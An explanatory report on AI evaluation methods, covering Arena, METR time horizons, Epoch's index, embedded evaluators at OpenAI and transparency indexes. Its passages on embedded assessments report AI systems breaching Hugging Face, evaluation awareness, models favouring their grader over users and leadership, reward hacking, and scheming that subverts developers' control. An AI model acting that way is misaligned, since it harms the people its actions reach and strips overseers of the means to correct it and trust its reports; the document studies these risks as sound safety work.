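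Arena's prompts are fresh, so developers can't memorise the answers, but they can still tune a model to please the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A few companies could test many variants privately and withdraw scores they did not like. The paper estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena also showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, according to the summary of that work in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

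A company can benefit from private testing through chance alone. If it tested 27 equally good variants, each rated from 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, random variation would give each rating a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of the 27 ratings would be roughly 22 points too high, enough to suggest a 53% win rate for a model that actually wins half its contests. New votes would gradually correct this error, but by then the company would already have announced the rating. If the variants differ in quality, private testing also lets the company release the one that voters like best.

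Arena replied that every developer was free to submit as many models as it liked, so it was not unfair for some to test more than others. That answers the charge of secret favours better than the charge of unequal results, because a small university group is unlikely to have 27 versions of a large model to submit. The paper also found that training on a little more Arena data could raise performance by up to 112% in relative terms, but that figure comes from ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, not from live votes.

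Arena became a company in 2025 and now sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. This does not prove bias, since its method is public and its voters do not know which model is which, but it makes full disclosure of private tests more important than when Arena was a student project.

### Measuring ability in human time

It is hard to tell from a percentage or an Arena rating what work a model could do. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

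According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one, two and four hours give a mean of two hours. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff check for runs that fooled the scoring program and for models that ran short of tokens.

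METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here, t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so the probability of success is one half.

A model with a horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6 has a σ(1.2), or 77%, chance of completing a 30-minute task, which is two halvings shorter, and a σ(−1.2), or 23%, chance of completing an eight-hour task, which is two doublings longer. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which σ(x) = 0.8, so x = 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, or about 24 minutes. A model with a "two-hour" horizon may therefore be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

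The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β. As METR (2026) acknowledges, a model that improves only on the hardest tasks therefore gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate applies to tasks of a given length as a group, and an agent's chances can differ widely from one task to the next. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

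### What the time horizons show

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. In a later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

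In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks and switched to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives old and new estimates.

| Model | Original tasks, minutes | Enlarged tasks, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
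| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

*50% time horizons from METR, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks most of the change came from the new tasks and random variation, but the new software also had some effect. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes under the new software, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes.

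The collection soon had too few hard tasks to measure newer models well. To locate the point where a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the number literally. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

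METR responded by adding much longer tasks, and in November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would pass 400 hours within a year, compared with about 130 hours at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months.

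A drawback of the longer scale is that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, and some of the experts would fail.

The update also includes a few tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it.

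### Disputes over the time horizon

Some critics doubt the human times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 29% of the 228 tasks as lacking valid timings and relying on an expert's estimate instead. METR also averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Mistiming every task by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would bend the line, and the reanalysis could not rule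 out one such error, which would arise if METR had given harder tasks to stronger people.

METR accepts that its task times are probably longer than an expert who already knows the project would need. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at Berkeley, question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data, difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model can thus go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did and moved some mid-range horizons outside METR's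 confidence intervals.

They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their own estimates of ability without converting them to minutes, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. METR may have measured progress well but expressed part of it in a misleading unit.

Another objection is that METR tests what companies train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks in the most important range were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning exercises, and that developers can buy practice material for both. The original collection had only 14 tasks in that range, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. METR's best reply is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels,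 though often from weaker data. The method did not transfer to questions about videos, where the time humans needed was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed.

The widest dispute concerns ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal tasks to estimate horizons at 80% reliability of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam inferred those estimates from the models' scores on another index, not from METR measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Some gap is real, however, because OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

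METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. In its follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. The chart is strong evidence that models are improving quickly at self-contained technical tasks, but weak evidence of how soon they could replace an employee.

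### Combining many benchmarks

When a benchmark is saturated, researchers move to a harder one and seldom go back to run the older models on it. Epoch AI's answer, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. The method comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In simplified form:

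expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability.

Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to place models that took different tests on the same scale. Let a equal 1, and suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On a hard test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though they have never taken the same test, and A should score about 2% on the hard one. Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the values that fit all of them best.

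Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It adjusts scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings. Using the best result avoids penalising a model for one bad setup, but may slightly favour models tested in more settings.

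Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Small leads on the overall index mean little because the intervals around the scores can overlap. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 with an interval of 155.4 to 165.8, and GPT-5.4 scored two points lower with an interval that covered mostly the same range.

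### How far open-weight models lag

The index also shows how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated open models' average lag at three months, or about seven points. By May 2026 it put the average for the period since January at four months, or eight points, which is the latest figure for general ability. The one-month increase is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

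The lag is longer on some specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to summarising the gap in a single number because doing so hides which abilities the open models have matched.

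The choice of benchmarks also affects how far behind open models appear. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Contamination could explain the difference, or developers of open models may tune them more closely to well-known tests. The private benchmarks may also cover subjects where open models are weaker. Until someone compares public and private questions of the same kind, four months is better treated as a low estimate of the lag than as its midpoint.

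## Assessing models from inside AI companies

Most benchmark scores describe a finished model and give little information about what it did during training or how the company's staff used it before release. Outsiders can't study either without the company's help. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses a company's models or practices. An embedded evaluator also sends staff to work inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let in four groups as embedded evaluators, and within three weeks it was arguing in public with one of them, Apollo Research, about how much Apollo could see.

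### Levels of access

Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface. Researchers call this black-box testing, because they see only the prompt and the reply. One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't or won't, because a cleverer prompt might have worked. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepts that black-box tests give a useful first assessment before release, but argues for access to the model's internals when evaluators look for deception and other behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that companies typically restrict outsiders to black-box testing. Those outsiders cannot examine a model's weights or its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

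Some evaluators get a model before the public does. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed or deceived, and how much it could help with laboratory work and hacking. At this stage a company can still fix the model or delay its release, but the final version may differ from the one the evaluators tested. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their conclusions less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

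Early access does not give evaluators any influence over the release, or even the right to publish their findings. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. No one formally expected its results to affect the companies' decisions.

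Internal documents let an evaluator check a company's reasoning as well as its model. Anthropic's risk reports explain how likely its models are to cause serious harm and why, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic gave METR existing internal material, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees for its review of a pilot report (METR, 2025). The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report.

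A review like this can expose a weak argument, or a public conclusion that the unpublished evidence doesn't support, but not what the company left out. METR acknowledged after the pilot that its practices would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review.

Companies may also let evaluators read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Two models can give the same harmless reply even though one considered deceiving the user first, and the chain of thought may reveal the difference. However, a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

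Assessors who work on site can combine different kinds of evidence. If they find something odd in a training log, they can ask the engineer responsible about it, open an earlier checkpoint and run a new test on it. Working on site is the best way to learn how a company trains, monitors and uses its models in practice. But assessors see only what the company permits, and they may become reluctant to criticise people they share an office with.

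### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three problems with this:

- A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the model that will succeed it.
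- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo cites METR's frontier risk report of May 2026 on this point.
- Models may recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

Evaluation awareness can make test results badly misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of trials as tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 1% of trials. Running more trials won't help, because each one has the same bias. According to Apollo Research, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

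These arguments became a practical concern in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo says the incident arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so tests of that checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo has a commercial interest in calling for more access, but its point about timing still holds.

Two outside evaluators investigated the attack. To find out whether an agent's behaviour was a one-off or a tendency, investigators need the record of what it did, earlier runs for comparison, and a chance to test the same model in similar situations. In July, METR outlined the questions that a thorough outside investigation of such incidents should answer and the access it might require.

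### From the September pledges to the November pilots

In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier AI companies called for the industry to pace the development of its most capable models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that companies committed to giving outsiders "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this pledge on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar one. Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies largely ignored their findings when making decisions.

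METR assessed Anthropic that autumn, and on 5 November it published a report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the findings raised concern that leading companies are close to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four groups that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for several of them at length.

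| Group | Subject of the assessment | Time, staff and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), then another test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run; the monitoring test has only preliminary agreement |
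| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

*Terms from the announcements by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Transluce.*

These are quite different arrangements. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's looks much like contract work. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, so it may make the models safer but does less to help outsiders judge whether they are safe. METR has more independence in choosing what to look for, although only within a single training run. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, the planned monitoring test would follow a stress test that METR and OpenAI recently carried out together.

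### The terms of the pilots

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to raw chains of thought. They will also see some of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from past runs, and documents from its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

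That is far more than a black-box tester sees, but Transluce says it is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Conversations with staff are one of the most restricted parts of Apollo's pilot. Its evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless they can establish it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

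There is a reasonable case for attestations. An employee may misremember something, and readers can hold the company responsible for a formal statement. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over information that Apollo cannot otherwise confirm, and an employee with a serious concern may hesitate to raise it if the company will hear about the conversation.

OpenAI can ask both groups to remove confidential information from their reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't make Apollo cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both groups can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions.

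Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This weakens one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators, that some of the worst risks arise before a model's release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see them. But the public won't be able to tell whether the committee acted on them.

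The same committee handles disputes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises it with its contact at the company, then with executives and the committee. It can also take a concern directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but the process has no arbitrator from outside the organisation.

OpenAI's protocols also cover responsible disclosure periods before publication, declarations of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period typically restricts how soon someone who has assessed a company can work for it. This matters because an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to avoid offending it.

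Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an outside assessment. SecureBio, which tests whether models have dangerous biological abilities and assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, also follows principles that expand on AEF-1. If enough evaluators report in the same way, readers will be able to compare what access each evaluator had. An assessment based on a few days' access to a chatbot should carry less weight than one based on six weeks of reading internal records.

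The terms come closest to the September promise of employee-like access by letting evaluators publish criticism and explain what they could not see. They fall furthest short on control, because OpenAI decides which models, records and people the evaluators can reach. Reporting these conditions helps readers interpret the results but does not compel OpenAI to improve the conditions.

### How Apollo could test its four claims

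A scheming AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Because people use the word in different ways, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo argues that a developer can't safely continue building frontier models unless it can confidently make four claims, which the pilot with OpenAI will examine:

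1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion, even when the testers are trying to provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo plans one report on the incentives created by training and another on the remaining claims.

Evaluators could examine those incentives by searching the training records for attempts in which a model earned a reward by undermining oversight. They could also give the same test to checkpoints from different stages of training. If later checkpoints were more likely to subvert their developers, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A thorough search that found no such rewards, together with a flat trend across checkpoints, would support it.

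Earlier research gives some grounds for concern. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models came to favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions, or over the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership, as reinforcement learning progressed. Pleasing a grader is different from subverting a developer, but a model that mainly pursues a high score might undermine oversight if doing so raised the score.

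For the claim about testing, Apollo would put models in situations where they had a reason and an opportunity to subvert their developers. Clear, repeated attempts would refute the claim. Good behaviour would be harder to interpret, because Apollo and OpenAI have shown that models act differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. Evaluators could use chains of thought to give more weight to trials in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test.

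Internal use is where a clean result is hardest to obtain, because the claim is that something never happened. One confirmed attempt would disprove it, while no sample of records could fully prove it. If models attempt subversion in a fraction p of their tasks, and evaluators read n randomly chosen records, the chance that none of those records contains an attempt is:

P(no attempts in the sample) = (1 − p)ⁿ

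When this probability is 5%, p is roughly 3/n. If Apollo read 30,000 records and found nothing, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 10,000. Over ten million tasks, that would still allow for up to 1,000 attempts. If reviewers recognised only half of the attempts they read, the limit would double to 2,000. Apollo could do better by searching the cases that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, provided that those monitors covered all internal use.

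Such a search would work only if the claim about detection is true. Apollo could test the claim on cases where the researchers already know that a model acted against its developers, for example because the researchers trained it to do so for the experiment. If reviewers or monitors often missed the reasoning in these cases, finding none in records of internal use would be weak evidence that a model had not acted against its developers.

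A single bad episode in a small part of the training data could be enough to refute the claim about incentives, but finding none there would provide almost no evidence about the rest of the data, and even less about internal use. Narrow access therefore makes an inconclusive report more likely. Readers could easily mistake such a report for a clean one, so it matters that Apollo can explain publicly what it was unable to examine.

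### The dispute over access

Critics said from the start that the pilots fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the groups had access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. Von Arx argued that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots.

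Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak's dismissal may have biased this judgement, but Korbak also knows the work at first hand as OpenAI's former technical contact for the two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz views the pilots more favourably, praising the choice of groups and pointing out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. However, OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which Mowshowitz reads as a retreat.

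OpenAI has good reasons for some of the restrictions. Its source code and unreleased models would be valuable to competitors and criminals, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assessments, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

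Security justifies screening staff, keeping the work on company devices and removing trade secrets from reports. It is a less convincing reason for a company to choose whom an evaluator may interview, since someone already cleared to read training records is not obviously a greater risk when talking to an engineer. Access to Slack is harder to decide because its messages include personal and commercial matters unrelated to safety, though OpenAI could give evaluators access to only the relevant channels.

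The disagreement sharpened in December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the four claims. Apollo had already said that the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

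Part of the disagreement may be about timing. OpenAI's plan has two stages, and Chen was talking about initial access, while Meinke meant the whole assessment. But even for the first stage, OpenAI had promised selected "models" and "checkpoints" in the plural, along with monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. That promise is hard to reconcile with access to one part of one model's training. If OpenAI kept to the scope Meinke described, Apollo could investigate some of the incentives created by training, but could say little about how the company's models behave in internal use. The two sides were still negotiating on 5 December.

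## Testing and grading companies without their cooperation

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce could work inside OpenAI only on terms the company accepted. Most researchers have only the public product and whatever the company chooses to publish. They can use what a company publishes to grade it on how much it discloses. They can also send the product prompts and study the answers, as long as the company doesn't close their accounts.

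### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 for what they tell the public about their leading models. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) first wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators, each with an example of a disclosure that would earn the point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

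The team then asked 23 companies to report on their own models, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports on six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using sources such as company websites, technical papers and filings with regulators. They also had an AI agent do the same search. On average, the agent found material the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and overlooked material they had found on eight. Some of what it found only looked relevant, so people had to check all of it.

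Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. All 13 companies then received their provisional scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. A company's total is the number of indicators it satisfies, so publishing terms of use counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests.

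IBM scored 95, the highest total in any edition, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which also sell mainly to other businesses. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Only four reported risk tests when they released their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much the overlap inflated the results. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released their models' weights but disclosed little else, and all scored between 26 and 32.

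### Comparing scores across years

The average company score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, which the 2025 paper rounds to 41. Meta came first in 2023 with 54 and Amazon last with 12. The top score rose to 85 in 2024. The December 2025 edition is the latest on CRFM's page. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) gives the 2025 average as 40 and cites the fall from 58 as evidence of growing secrecy.

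| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

*Scores out of 100, from the totals and yearly changes that Wan and colleagues report. AI21 Labs, also in both later editions, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, after a fall of less than ten points in the last year.*

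Roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the average came from changes in which companies were included. Among the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the average fell by only five or six points. Five companies from 2024 dropped out, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team revised, split or merged the rest. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague list of its model's abilities, but now it must list the ones it specifically trained the model to have.

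A third problem is that who writes a company's report may affect its score. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used reports from 14 companies, which could disclose new information in them. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six whose reports were written by the researchers averaged 25. Companies that take part may be more open anyway, but some facts, such as how a company organises its staff, are hard to find from outside. Mistral's score fell by 37 points after it stopped writing its own report and its leading model changed from open-weight to closed.

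Direct comparisons of what a company disclosed from one year to the next are more reliable than the averages. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Some companies have clearly become more secretive, while IBM and Writer became more open.

### Whether the scores reward paperwork

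Soon after the first edition, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) objected to the whole approach in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, which EleutherAI also published. They argue that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Lambert prefers to define transparency as openness in good faith. The 2025 edition remains open to this criticism because it excludes nonprofit and academic developers, so Ai2's fully open models do not appear alongside IBM's.

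The scores are even less suitable as a measure of safety. A company earns the point for risk evaluation by publishing its results, whatever they show. Writer's total is more than twice OpenAI's, but OpenAI satisfied more of the indicators on risks (60% to 40%) and on safeguards built into the model (80% to 40%). Under a rule added in 2025, a company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it. Writer told the researchers that it lacked information about how its customers use its models, but it still scored 100% on usage data, probably with the help of this rule.

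*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes the index's aims as encouraging companies to disclose more and helping people see whether the industry is becoming more open. The team does not present it as a safety rating. The stricter 2025 indicators partly answer the complaint about paperwork. For example, the team now counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the company has published its code and prompts.

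The process has also produced new information about how companies protect their model weights from theft. An earlier review found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about this, though they had promised the US government that they would secure the weights. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed their measures, some for the first time. The index is therefore a good record of what companies reveal, but its results on risks and safeguards are more useful than the total score for readers who care about safety.

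### The AI Agent Index

Companies disclose even less about the safety of AI agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates and then applied three sets of criteria:

- **Agency:** the agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, make changes on a computer, and adapt to new tasks.
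- **Impact:** it needed at least one sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth $1 billion.
- **Practicality:** members of the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without software engineering skills.

The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent. Eight concerned safety measures such as guardrails, internal and outside tests, and sandboxing (isolating an agent so that its mistakes can't spread). The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).

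| Type of agent | Number | Safety entries without public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

*Counts from Staufer and colleagues.*

Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. The team found documented outside testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Only four agents had their own system cards. Most of the others run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those companies' safety reports describe the models, but an agent's tools and permissions create risks that tests of the model alone can miss.

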